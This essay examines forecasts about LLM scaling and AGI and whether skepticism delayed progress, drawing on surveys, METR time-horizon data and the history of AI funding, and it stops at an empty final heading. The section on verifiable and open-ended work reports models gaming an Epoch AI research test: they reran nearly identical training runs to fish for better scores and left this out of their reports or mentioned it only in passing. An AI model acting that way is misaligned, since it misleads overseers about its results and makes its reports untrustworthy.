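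In March 2022, Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine Nautilus. He was more cautious in the text than in the title, writing that the field "may already be running into scaling limits." He argued that the measures that had improved with scale did not capture real comprehension, and he wanted researchers to combine neural networks with systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules.

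The title of Marcus's article has proved wrong. A reader who relied on it would not have expected GPT-4, the Riemann proof, or the advances between them. The article's hedged sentence is harder to refute, and the scaling laws themselves include one kind of diminishing returns. Marcus can also point out that the article was largely about truthfulness and reliability, which have improved less than mathematics has. The article was still a poor forecast despite its defensible qualifications, because its title was wrong and most people remember the title.

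Marcus recalled the reaction in a February essay for Fortune (2025). Altman had written, "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic." LeCun had replied that AI was not "hitting a wall", and neither were cars with AI-powered driving assistance. LeCun sided with Altman against Marcus two months after his own skeptical prediction about the pushed table. His positions were consistent, because he doubted that text was enough but had great faith in deep learning. The skeptics were never one camp, so one skeptic's failed prediction may not count against another.

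In 2022 Marcus also offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not exist by 2029. To win, Musk would have needed AI to pass at least three of five tests: following a film, understanding a novel, cooking competently in any kitchen, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and translating any published mathematical proof into a form a computer can check. Musk did not accept. The mathematical test now looks within reach, since AI systems write enormous computer-checked proofs, but the robot experiments described earlier suggest that passing the cooking test is much further off.

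At the end of 2024, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, agreed to a similar bet with Marcus. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten hard tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing biographies without obvious fabrications and making Nobel-quality discoveries with little or no human involvement. If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to charity, and if Brundage loses, he gives $20,000. At those odds the bet favours Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 10/11, or about 91%, while Marcus needs a chance above only about 9%.

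### The survey of AI researchers

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published the most widely cited evidence of general doubt in a report on the future of AI research, AAAI (2025). The association's president, Francesca Rossi, led a panel of 24 experienced researchers who worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, according to The Decoder. The panel also surveyed 475 people, 67% of whom worked in universities and 19% in companies. According to van der Weij's summary, 76% thought scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI.

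The question covered all current AI approaches, though The Decoder's headline presented the responses as skepticism about language models. Someone who expected AGI to need one new idea on top of existing methods could have chosen "unlikely" without thinking that LLMs were a dead end. Altman might have chosen it too, since he is betting on a new architecture.

The 76% figure is also a share of people and doesn't measure how sure each of them was. A researcher who gave scaling a 30% chance of producing AGI would probably call it unlikely. The survey therefore shows that doubt was common, but it is weak evidence that researchers were too certain. It doesn't show that they were wrong either, because the question had no deadline and there is no agreed test for AGI.

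The answers are also dated. The panel worked when reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 were new, and it listed long-term planning among the weaknesses of the systems of the time. Some of the largest gains since then have been on long tasks. The answers are a good record of opinion in early 2025, but they don't reliably show what the same people would say now.

### Altman's forecasts and GPT-5

In January 2025, Altman wrote on his blog, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI", in the traditional sense of the term. Nobody can properly judge whether he was right, because a person can know how to build something for years before building it. But the claim fits poorly with his later bet on a new architecture, since someone who already knows how to build AGI has less need of a breakthrough.

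In the same post, Altman made a more testable forecast: in 2025 the first AI agents might "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce. Evidence from his own company suggests he was early. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median member of its research organisation made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026. The agents' total running time did not overtake the hours people worked until June. If researchers at OpenAI were only starting to rely on agents in January 2026, agents cannot have transformed many ordinary companies in 2025.

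Other advocates hedged in similar ways. Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei said AGI "could come as early as 2026". That year is nearly over, and the best models still fall short of people at much intellectual work. But this doesn't prove Amodei's forecast wrong, because he said only "could". Marcus's remark about scaling limits is just as hard to disprove, because he said "may".

GPT-5 is the best-known case of advocates expecting too much. When OpenAI released it in August 2025, Altman compared using it to consulting a "PhD-level expert". One measure of the disappointment is the time horizon, a statistic from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled reasonably strong arguments that a model might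 reach eight hours by then. METR put GPT-5 at a little over two. Time horizons had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024, so progress had sped up but without a very large jump.

People who took GPT-5 as a sign that scaling had stalled soon faced evidence of unexpectedly fast progress. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40 hours. The best measured model then stood at about five hours. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already felt "much too conservative".

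*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they could finish was doubling every 3.6 months. Forty hours is the top of Cotra's range, though METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime. Models reached the eight-hour mark, which had seemed possible for August 2025, about half a year late.

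### The research intern

In October 2025, Altman said OpenAI was on track to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*). On 6 September 2026, the company announced that it had reached the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

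Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, taken the measurements and judged the result. It also noted that most of the evidence concerned spending. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and its median researcher used over $600 of computing a day at customer prices. These figures show that researchers find agents worth running, but not how good the agents' work is.

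OpenAI also measured agents' success at tasks of several lengths, judged by how long a person would need, and found that it improved from January to July. But in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, a person had to step in at least once. The definition allows for that, since it requires only work "under human direction", and human interns need help too. It is harder to confirm that agents can do jobs that take a few days. A success rate for jobs of that length, with the number of interventions, would settle most of the argument.

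*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives figures from November showing that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. An intern with that record would be useful but would need supervision. The goal was probably met on time by OpenAI's own definition, but it still has not been met for anyone who expected a system that could take a vague request and return dependable results a few days later.

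### Identity as an explanation

Altman said the skeptics were so certain because some people tie their identity to a position. Research on forecasting gives this some support. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed 284 experts on politics and economics for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Those who explained the world through one big idea made worse forecasts than those who drew on many. When their forecasts failed, experts often said they had almost been right or had only got the timing wrong.

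Both camps in the scaling debate use these defences. Skeptics can say that the wall was real but concerned reliability, and advocates can say that agents did join the workforce, a year late. "Scaling will get there" and "LLMs are a dead end" are also both big ideas of the kind that Tetlock found made forecasters less accurate.

Altman's use of the word "generation" could suggest another explanation, that older scientists resist new ideas. David Hull and two colleagues tested this idea in 1978 by studying which British scientists accepted evolution after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Age explained less than a tenth of the variation. Age doesn't explain the scaling debate well either, since Hinton and LeCun belong to roughly the same generation and disagree about how far LLMs can go.

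People with no position to defend made the same mistake, which is a stronger reason to doubt the identity explanation. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely an AI system was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people chosen for their accuracy on earlier questions, put the chance at about 2%, and AI specialists put it at about 9%. Two companies' systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

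A Brier score squares the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so zero is perfect and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The superforecasters scored about 0.95 on this question and the specialists 0.83. One question can't show that a forecaster is badly calibrated, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. But the professional forecasters had no stake in a public feud with OpenAI. Altman's other explanation, that people think poorly about exponential growth, fits their error and LeCun's equally well.

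Whether people have tied their identity to a position also doesn't show whether they are right. Hinton and LeCun kept working on neural networks in the 1990s and 2000s, when most of the field had lost interest. Critics could have said that the two were committed to a position and ignoring the data. Even if that was true of their psychology, as it may have been, the critics would still have been wrong about neural networks.

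Greenblatt had weighed arguments for very fast progress and wrote down how the results fell short. Cotra predicted a number that proved too low and said so within two months. They could check their expectations against the results because they had named a quantity and a date. LeCun, Marcus and Altman, by contrast, have mostly argued over whether a technology leads to AGI, and no single result would require any of them to concede.

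### What the skeptics said next

LeCun's main position did not change after the Stanford class. In January 2026 he had warned that the industry was heading toward a "dead end", according to NYU's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026), which summarised an interview with The New York Times. He took the same position in Paris in June and in Seoul in October.

His claim has changed, however. In 2022 he gave an example of a question, posed in words, that he said no text model would ever answer. By 2026 he was describing things a machine must do in the physical world. The newer claim is harder to refute with a chatbot and easier to defend on present evidence.

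In June, Marcus turned to the finances of AI. *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines* (Ma, 2026) reported his warning that the companies building giant data centres could face small margins, intense competition and high expenses. The comparison is a good one, but it is compatible with AI working well, since airlines struggle to profit from a technology that works extremely well and that almost everyone wants to use. A person can accept every capability Altman expects from scaling and still agree with Marcus about the investment.

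Marcus has not withdrawn his view that scaling alone falls short of AGI. But his doubts now concern how general the models are and whether they will be profitable, which is quite different from claiming that progress has hit a wall.

Altman has changed his mind about what is missing more than either of them. In 2023 he doubted that LLMs alone would be enough, in January 2025 he was confident, and in 2026 he was looking for a successor to the transformer. His belief in the value of scaling did not change. These shifts are understandable because the evidence changed quickly, but they are hard to reconcile with the suggestion that the data had made the answer obvious to anyone willing to look.

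### How reliable the models are

The skeptics were most successful when they predicted that models would remain unreliable. In March 2024, Marcus predicted that the year would bring no robust solution to hallucination, the tendency of models to state false things as fact. He was right, and checking a model's output is still a large part of the work of using one.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts based on METR's plot with internal figures from OpenAI and Google on how agents perform at their employees' real tasks. He used the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time, a stricter standard than the usual one. Extrapolating from METR's plot gave 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. That was 133 times OpenAI's estimate and 177 times Google's, which works out to about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

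Comparing the same models on both measures shrinks the ratios to 33 and 41. Against *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, the ratios are 111 and 114. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

Part of the gap comes from the tasks. Benchmark tasks are possible and have clear success criteria, while a researcher at OpenAI may ask for something vague or impossible. Naam discusses impossible requests as an objection to his argument. Anthropic may also be ahead of the other two, but it has published less data of this kind. The internal numbers therefore probably understate what models can do at their best, though vague and impossible requests are part of the work an employer would give them.

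The length of task a model can complete depends heavily on the success rate required. OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours is close to the 50% threshold METR uses, so the comparable internal horizon would be around two hours. At 80%, the horizon is 12 minutes, roughly a tenth as long. The longer figure applies to people who can easily discard bad attempts, such as a mathematician with a proof checker, and the shorter one to people who must trust each answer.

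Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Verifiable and open-ended work

Many skeptics now accept that progress is very fast on verifiable tasks, whose answers a computer or an expert can check decisively, but think it is slower on open-ended ones. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between the two. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, so their view differs from the one Altman attacked. In their group's first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers leading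 AI agents produced.

If the gap exists because reinforcement learning needs answers that developers can check, more of the same training will widen it until developers find a way to grade judgment.

Epoch AI ran the most detailed public test in October. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which models had to rediscover Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique they had never seen. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access. They had to think of ideas, write the code, run experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next.

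On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But its method slowed training, and when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar running times, the figure fell to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier techniques. Fable 5 found no real improvement.

Both models reported inflated results. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good score, and their records show that they recognised this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. This is a form of fabrication that takes more work to detect, because a supervisor has to repeat the analysis.

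The models had trouble carrying out a research idea as well as coming up with one. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that was probably trained on the SDPO paper, scored highest by partly rebuilding the technique, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments.

The test is limited because Epoch chose a technique that had already succeeded, out of all the ideas that human researchers tried over the same period. Most people given 3,000 hours of processor time and told to match a good recent paper would fail too. The result shows that these models could not reliably produce an advance of that quality, but it doesn't show that they cannot do research.

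It also complicates the distinction between verifiable and open-ended work. The models had a computer-calculated score to improve, but each measurement was slow, expensive and noisy, so they could not learn from thousands of quick attempts as they can with a proof. How expensive and noisy the feedback is may matter more than whether a correct answer exists. OpenAI's figures also suggest this, since its agents did much better at watching training runs than at writing complex inference code, even though code is the standard example of something a computer can check.

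METR's November update included tasks that depend more directly on judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the addition of much longer and more open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although the same systems can do a week of programming.

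Statisticians have questioned how much the plot can show. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, so the plot overstates early progress relative to recent progress.

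The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every alternative analysis, but that errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An estimated horizon of one 40-hour working week could therefore be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

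The months of collaboration behind the Riemann proof are also evidence of progress on longer work, as is an experiment by METR. It randomly assigned people to use either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5 while they spent eight hours making a training program run faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because running time is easy to measure, the result is stronger evidence of progress on long work than of progress in judgment.

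A heavily redacted METR study of Anthropic suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at the company, Newsroom America reported. Research progress depends on many decisions that no program can grade, so a doubling would mean that models help a great deal even with work they can't do alone. People may still be making those decisions, as they are at OpenAI, where high-level planning makes up very little of what agents write.

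There is therefore good evidence for the gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe. It is less clear whether the gap is growing, because few open-ended tests have run long enough to show a trend. Owen and Bye think recent models did far better on their task than models from a year earlier would have, and they plan to repeat the task with other discoveries.

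## Whether doubt about scaling delayed the field

Several skeptics made bad forecasts, but a bad forecast doesn't delay research by itself. Skeptics delayed the field only if their doubts about scaling led them to withhold something researchers needed, such as money, computing power, jobs or space at conferences, at a time when the work could otherwise have been done.

Doubt can delay only work that is feasible at the time, which rules out many cases. A funding agency that refused to pay for a chatbot like ChatGPT in 1990 would have delayed nothing, because nobody could have built one at any price. Competition also limits delays. If one lab turns down an idea and a rival takes it up a year later, the field loses about a year, even if the first lab keeps doubting the idea for much longer.

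### Critics who cut off money

The doubters with the most power over funding came decades before LLMs. *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (Church, 2011) describes three of them, who all opposed the data-driven methods popular in the 1950s and 1960s. John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, chaired a 1966 report that led to a collapse in funding for machine translation. His 1969 letter "Whither Speech Recognition" also discouraged funding for speech recognition. The linguist Noam Chomsky and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky raised theoretical objections. Church, a computational linguist who helped revive the data-driven methods, writes that all three men's arguments "caused a number of severe funding winters".

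Chomsky criticized the n-gram model, which predicts each word from the few words before it. In a sentence that begins "The man who said that", the speaker can insert a clause of any length before "is arriving today", and the verb must still agree with "man". A model that uses only the previous four words can't track that agreement. Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a perceptron, a neural network with one layer of adjustable connections, can't learn some very simple rules, such as "true if exactly one of two inputs is true". If the four possible pairs of inputs are plotted as the corners of a square, the two true cases sit at opposite corners, and no straight line separates them from the false ones.

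Chomsky's and Minsky's objections were correct about the methods of their time, and scaling those methods would not have overcome them. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10^20 possible five-word sequences, so even an enormous collection of text contains almost none of them. Chomsky's objection does not apply to today's LLMs because they have a different design, and networks with more layers can learn Minsky's rule. It was a mistake, though, to treat the objections as arguments against learning from data in general.

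Wilks (1996), in *Machine translation*, complained that weak arguments of Chomsky's had "succeeded in repressing empirical methods for 30 years". The doubters were probably responsible for only some of that delay, because even a well-funded translation project in 1970 would have had very little digital text to learn from. Church, quoting a 1993 article he co-wrote, notes that a collection of one million words had counted as large only ten years before the article. By comparison, GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens.

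By 1988 IBM had enough text and computing power to try having computers learn translation from statistics. Jelinek, who headed the IBM group, looks back on this work in his speech *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009), which includes an anonymous review of the group's paper for COLING, a major conference on language and computing. The reviewer wrote, "The crude force of computers is not science," and called the paper "simply beyond the scope of COLING" (reproduced in the blog post *The crude force of computers is not science*, 2010). Somers (1990) recalled that when IBM's Peter Brown presented the approach at Carnegie Mellon University, the reaction was "hostile, to say the least".

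The review is the best written record of the attitude Altman describes, since it rejects computing power as a way of doing science. But it delayed very little. COLING still published IBM's work that year, and IBM paid for its own research. Church dates the field's turn towards statistical methods to 1988. The skeptics also had some evidence for their doubts. In *Developments in MT Research in the US*, Wilks (1993) judged that IBM's system had done better than many skeptics expected but had still not equalled SYSTRAN, an older commercial program.

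### LeCun among the doubted

Neural networks took longer to gain acceptance. In the World Economic Forum's *Google co-founder Sergey Brin* (2017), Brin says that when he trained as a computer scientist in the 1990s, "everybody knew that AI didn't work". People had tried neural networks, he says, and "none of it worked".

LeCun kept working on neural networks. In his conversation with Manyika, he recalls that he, Hinton and Bengio rebranded them as "deep learning" to revive interest. He says a new idea can take five to thirty years to change an industry, and gives deep learning as an example.

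This is the strongest case in which doubt helped cause a long delay, but it fits Altman's accusation badly. If the generation that held the field back was the people who dismissed neural networks, LeCun spent much of his career opposing them.

Computing power was the scarce resource. A reader commenting on the 2020 essay *Are we in an AI overhang?* recalls a forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec assumed that nobody would let AI researchers use a supercomputer until AI had succeeded, so the field would have to wait until a graduate student could afford the hardware. That is roughly what happened. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, a student of Hinton's, trained the image-recognition network AlexNet on two video-game graphics cards. The fastest supercomputer of 2000 was already more powerful than those two cards.

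But Krizhevsky also needed more than a million labelled photographs, and ImageNet, the collection he used, dates only from 2009. He also relied on some recent training techniques. With a supercomputer and a sympathetic funder, someone might have had the same success a few years earlier. Success ten years earlier seems unlikely, unless the funder had also paid for the labelled photographs.

When results arrived, most doubters changed their minds quickly. LeCun recalls that within eighteen months of the first papers showing that deep learning improved speech recognition, practically every speech recogniser on mobile phones used a neural network. Image recognition followed within months in 2013. If the doubters' identity had depended on neural networks failing, they would have held out longer.

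### What researchers already knew about scale

By the 2010s few people in machine learning doubted that more data helped. In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill trained programs to choose between easily confused words, such as "to" and "too", on collections of up to a billion words, and accuracy kept improving as the collections grew. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) cites their work among the evidence that more data helps, and describes this as "long" recognised by researchers.

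In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu used about 50 years of processor time to train networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on increasing amounts of data. In all four areas, the error fell as a power law as the data grew. Better designs lowered the error but didn't change how steeply it fell. Two years before OpenAI published its own scaling laws, the team concluded that its results "underscore the importance of continued computational scaling". They also wrote that it was "widely believed" that training larger models on more data improves accuracy.

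So nobody suppressed the basic idea, but far fewer people accepted the stronger claim that a network trained only to predict text would learn to translate, program and reason if it became large enough. The Baidu experiments couldn't establish that, because the team trained a separate network for each job. In 2017 a scientist could accept every curve in the paper and still think that a giant text predictor would cost a great deal and only autocomplete text.

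Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his March 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that simpler methods that made better use of growing computing power had eventually overtaken programs built on researchers' own knowledge. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He thought the field had still not learned this lesson. The essay is useful evidence because Sutton had no stake in OpenAI's reputation. But the methods he favoured won in all his examples, so the essay is better evidence that researchers disliked the lesson than of how much time the field lost as a result.

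### A skeptical majority without the chips

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, two years after GPT-3 and a few months before ChatGPT. The results cover 327 people who had each co-authored at least two recent papers at the field's main conferences.

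Only 17% of these researchers agreed that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. That was a strong claim, and a person could reject it while expecting a great deal from bigger models. But more than 72% thought the field focused too much on scale, shortly before scaling transformed it. Altman is right that skeptics of scaling were common.

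But they had little control over the resources that scaling needed. About 73% worked in universities, which couldn't afford the largest models. Most (82%) expected companies to produce the most-cited papers of the next ten years, and 74% thought private firms had too much influence on the field.

Skeptics who control no chips can also slow a field by discouraging others from working on a topic. Michael and colleagues point out that young researchers may avoid a topic they think is important if their colleagues don't seem to value it. But respondents to their survey guessed, on average, that 47% of the others believed in scaling, almost three times the true figure. A student who shared that impression would have had less reason to avoid scaling than one who knew the true figure. The survey reached only about 5% of eligible researchers and over-represented Americans and probably Twitter users,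 so its exact percentages deserve some caution.

### Resistance at OpenAI

Altman has described the early opposition to scaling several times. At a student event in February 2026, he said that OpenAI's bet on scaling was "incredibly unpopular" in 2014, according to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026). OpenAI was not founded until December 2015, so he or the newspaper must have been imprecise about the date. He also said that GPT-2 was the first model to make it clear that the scaling hypothesis was fundamentally correct.

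Before GPT-2 appeared in February 2019, believers in scaling had, by Altman's own account, a promising idea but no decisive evidence for it, so a scientist who doubted them in 2017 was not ignoring the data.

The most useful independent witness is David Luan, who led engineering at OpenAI and then worked on language models at Google. In the Latent Space interview *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, Luan says the GPT-2 paper, which he helped write, had an extremely short section on the model because it was an ordinary transformer. He remembers thinking that the field's veterans were "going to hate this" and complain that it contained "no novelty". He also says that only a few years before the interview, people still "refused to accept" that progress in AI came mainly from computing power.

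Luan supports Altman's description of the mood, and he was running his own company when he did so, with no reason to flatter OpenAI. But his memory about GPT-2 is of a criticism he expected. OpenAI published the GPT-2 paper itself, so no reviewer could have stopped it. In 2020 NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, gave the GPT-3 paper one of its three best-paper awards, which suggests that its reviewers did not dislike work on scale.

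Luan also gives the managers' side of Altman's story about staff who wanted a more varied portfolio. Luan pushed the lab away from letting researchers choose their own projects and towards a few "giant swings". The managers prevailed, so the dissent can't have delayed OpenAI much.

Suppliers are a better example of doubters with power. *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* (龙) contains a transcript of a July 2026 podcast interview in which Altman recalls asking cloud companies, chip makers and energy suppliers for far more capacity. Nearly all of them told him he was completely crazy, saying that they had seen booms and busts before and that no industry grew in a straight line. Microsoft was the first to agree, and Oracle became another important partner.

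These companies controlled what OpenAI needed, and many refused because they doubted the plan. But they were judging future sales, while Altman's complaint at Stanford was about scientists. Their refusals also came late. Altman says OpenAI became truly convinced only around GPT-4, so the suppliers could hardly have slowed GPT-2 or GPT-3 by rejecting plans OpenAI hadn't yet made.

Altman also admits in the interview that he shared their worry. At the start of 2025, OpenAI feared that revenue wouldn't keep up with its spending on computing power, so it expanded into consumer apps and media as a hedge. He now finds that absurd, because demand grew so quickly. An energy company that doubted the demand for AI earlier wasn't being stubborn if the head of OpenAI could still doubt it two years after ChatGPT.

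### Google's missed chance

Google is the best evidence that doubt slowed LLMs, because it had nearly everything it needed to build them. Its researchers invented the transformer in 2017, and it had huge data centres and its own AI chips (TPUs). Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, was already talking about models with a trillion parameters.

In *Google Origins and AI Futures*, Brin (2025) admits that Google "messed up". After publishing the transformer paper, he says, Google didn't take it very seriously and didn't necessarily invest in scaling up computing power. Google was also "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". OpenAI "ran with it", partly thanks to former Google employees such as Ilya Sutskever.

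Luan also points to how Google allocated chips, a cause unrelated to opinions about scaling. Google Brain, the company's main AI lab in California, gave its researchers credits to spend on chips at prices set by supply and demand. To run a giant job, Luan says, a researcher "had to convince like 19 or 20" colleagues to stop working. While OpenAI was training GPT-3, Luan worried that Shazeer would get there first, but later learned that Google's team had never managed to gather enough chips. Luan thinks Google "would have destroyed us" if it had given Shazeer half of its TPUs.

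A market like that can block a large project even if everyone in it believes in scaling, because each person still has their own project to finish. Someone with authority could have overruled the market, but Brin's account suggests that the people in charge weren't interested enough. Doubt, or at least indifference, was therefore part of the cause, though the lab's organisation would have slowed a large project anyway.

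Google kept its chatbots from the public because it feared embarrassment, which is different from doubting that scaling would work. A company has more reason to worry about what a chatbot might say if it expects people to use it. OpenAI also delayed a release, withholding the full version of GPT-2 for nine months in 2019 because it took the technology seriously enough to fear misuse.

LeCun founded Meta's AI research lab, but there is little evidence that he held back LLMs there. He stopped running the lab day to day in 2018 and became chief AI scientist. In May 2022 Meta released OPT, a language model as big as GPT-3. That November it released Galactica, an LLM for scientists. Meta took the public demo down after three days because critics showed that the model made up convincing nonsense, though LeCun defended it.

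LeCun may have had a less direct influence. He told Manyika that he wasn't particularly interested in language processing, and that at Meta he tried to hire the best people, give them what they needed and "get out of the way". He believes breakthroughs come from that kind of freedom, and deep learning is evidence for that view. But Luan blames a similar management style for Google's failure to build GPT-3. A lab run this way can be slow to concentrate its computing power on one project, even if its leader doesn't forbid anything.

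### GPT-3 on the chips of 2015

How much sooner anyone could have built GPT-3 depends partly on the computation needed to train it. At six operations per parameter per token, training its 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens took about 3 × 10^23 operations.

Nvidia's Titan X, a graphics card popular with AI researchers in 2015, could do at most about 6.6 trillion operations a second. Its A100, launched in May 2020, could do 312 trillion at the lower precision that labs now use for most of the work. Training runs reach only a fraction of the maximum speed, so the table uses 30% for both. Each price is Nvidia's list price for a complete machine divided by the number of processors in it. A machine with four Titan X cards was $15,000, and one with eight A100s was $199,000.

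| Training GPT-3 | Titan X (2015) | A100 (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Processor-years at maximum speed | 1,500 | 32 |
| Processor-years at 30% of maximum speed | 5,000 | 106 |
| Processors needed to finish in three months | 20,000 | 425 |
| Price per processor, including its share of the machine | $3,750 | $25,000 |
| Cost of the machines | $75 million | $11 million |

The newer chip is 47 times faster but costs almost seven times as much, so the machines for the job became about seven times cheaper in five years. In 2015, Google could easily have paid $75 million, but that was far more than a university could afford. It was also far too much for OpenAI, which spent only about $8 million on cloud computing in all of 2017.

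But the 2015 figure is much too low. Training a model like GPT-3 takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 2.8 terabytes, not counting intermediate results. A Titan X has 12 gigabytes, so a lab would have had to split each copy of the model over more than 230 cards. With the A100, which launched with 40 gigabytes, the number falls to 70. Cards that share a model must exchange results constantly, and the 2015 boxes had no fast network between them, so the cards would have been idle most of the time and run at well under 30% of their maximum speed. With 20,000 cards, some would also have failed every day.

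Even the machine that OpenAI used ran at less than 30% of its maximum speed. Microsoft had built it with fast connections for this kind of work, and its processors were Nvidia V100s, introduced in 2017. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), Patterson and colleagues at Google put the speed at about 25 trillion operations a second per chip, a fifth of the maximum. At that rate, GPT-3 took about 400 processor-years to train. The calculation also leaves out electricity, salaries, failed runs and the smaller experiments from which OpenAI learned how to train such a model.

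Transformers had not been invented in 2015, so no amount of money could have scaled one up. The best language models of the time were LSTMs, which process text one word at a time. When OpenAI compared the two designs in its 2020 scaling paper, LSTMs gained almost nothing from text more than about a hundred tokens back, while transformers kept improving. A giant LSTM might have been impressive, but it probably would have done little to convince skeptics that scaling worked.

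Labs also had to invent ways to split one network across many chips and to train at lower precision without errors. Most of that work dates from 2017 to 2019. A lab with more faith in scaling would have had a reason to start it earlier, so doubt may have contributed to the engineering delay. The lack of a suitable architecture is harder to blame on skeptics.

Smaller experiments were affordable much sooner. A run with a hundredth of GPT-3's computing power, roughly the scale of GPT-2, would have taken about 50 processor-years on Titan X cards, as much processor time as Hestness and colleagues used at Baidu in 2017. As soon as the transformer appeared, a large company could have built something like GPT-2 for around a million dollars. No one did so for twenty months, and more enthusiasm would have made the most difference during that period.

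### What doubt is good for

In 2017 nobody knew which project to scale, so it is only in hindsight that it's easy to say Google should have given Shazeer half of its chips. OpenAI was putting much of its effort into reinforcement learning, including a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2. Luan now calls learning everything from scratch in that way "a pretty terrible way" to reach general intelligence, because a model can learn much faster by imitating what people have written. A manager who believed in scaling in 2017 and gave half the company's chips to the most exciting project could easily have picked the wrong one.

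Doubters also force advocates to produce better evidence. LeCun told Manyika that he had seen ideas rise through industrial labs and "appear amazing" because nobody challenged them. He said peer review can stop researchers from fooling themselves, though it feels brutal. IBM's translation researchers had to win over a hostile audience with their results, and eventually they did.

Brin goes further, saying that algorithms have improved AI more than scaling has over the past decade. He says people notice the data centres, but more computing power is "the dessert" after the main course of algorithmic work. He gave no figures, and Luan instead sees the era as a story of computing power. If Brin is even partly right, some of the researchers who doubted that size was enough, and so worked on better methods, sped up the field. Their improvements also made each later training run more productive.

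### Whether a delay would have been a loss

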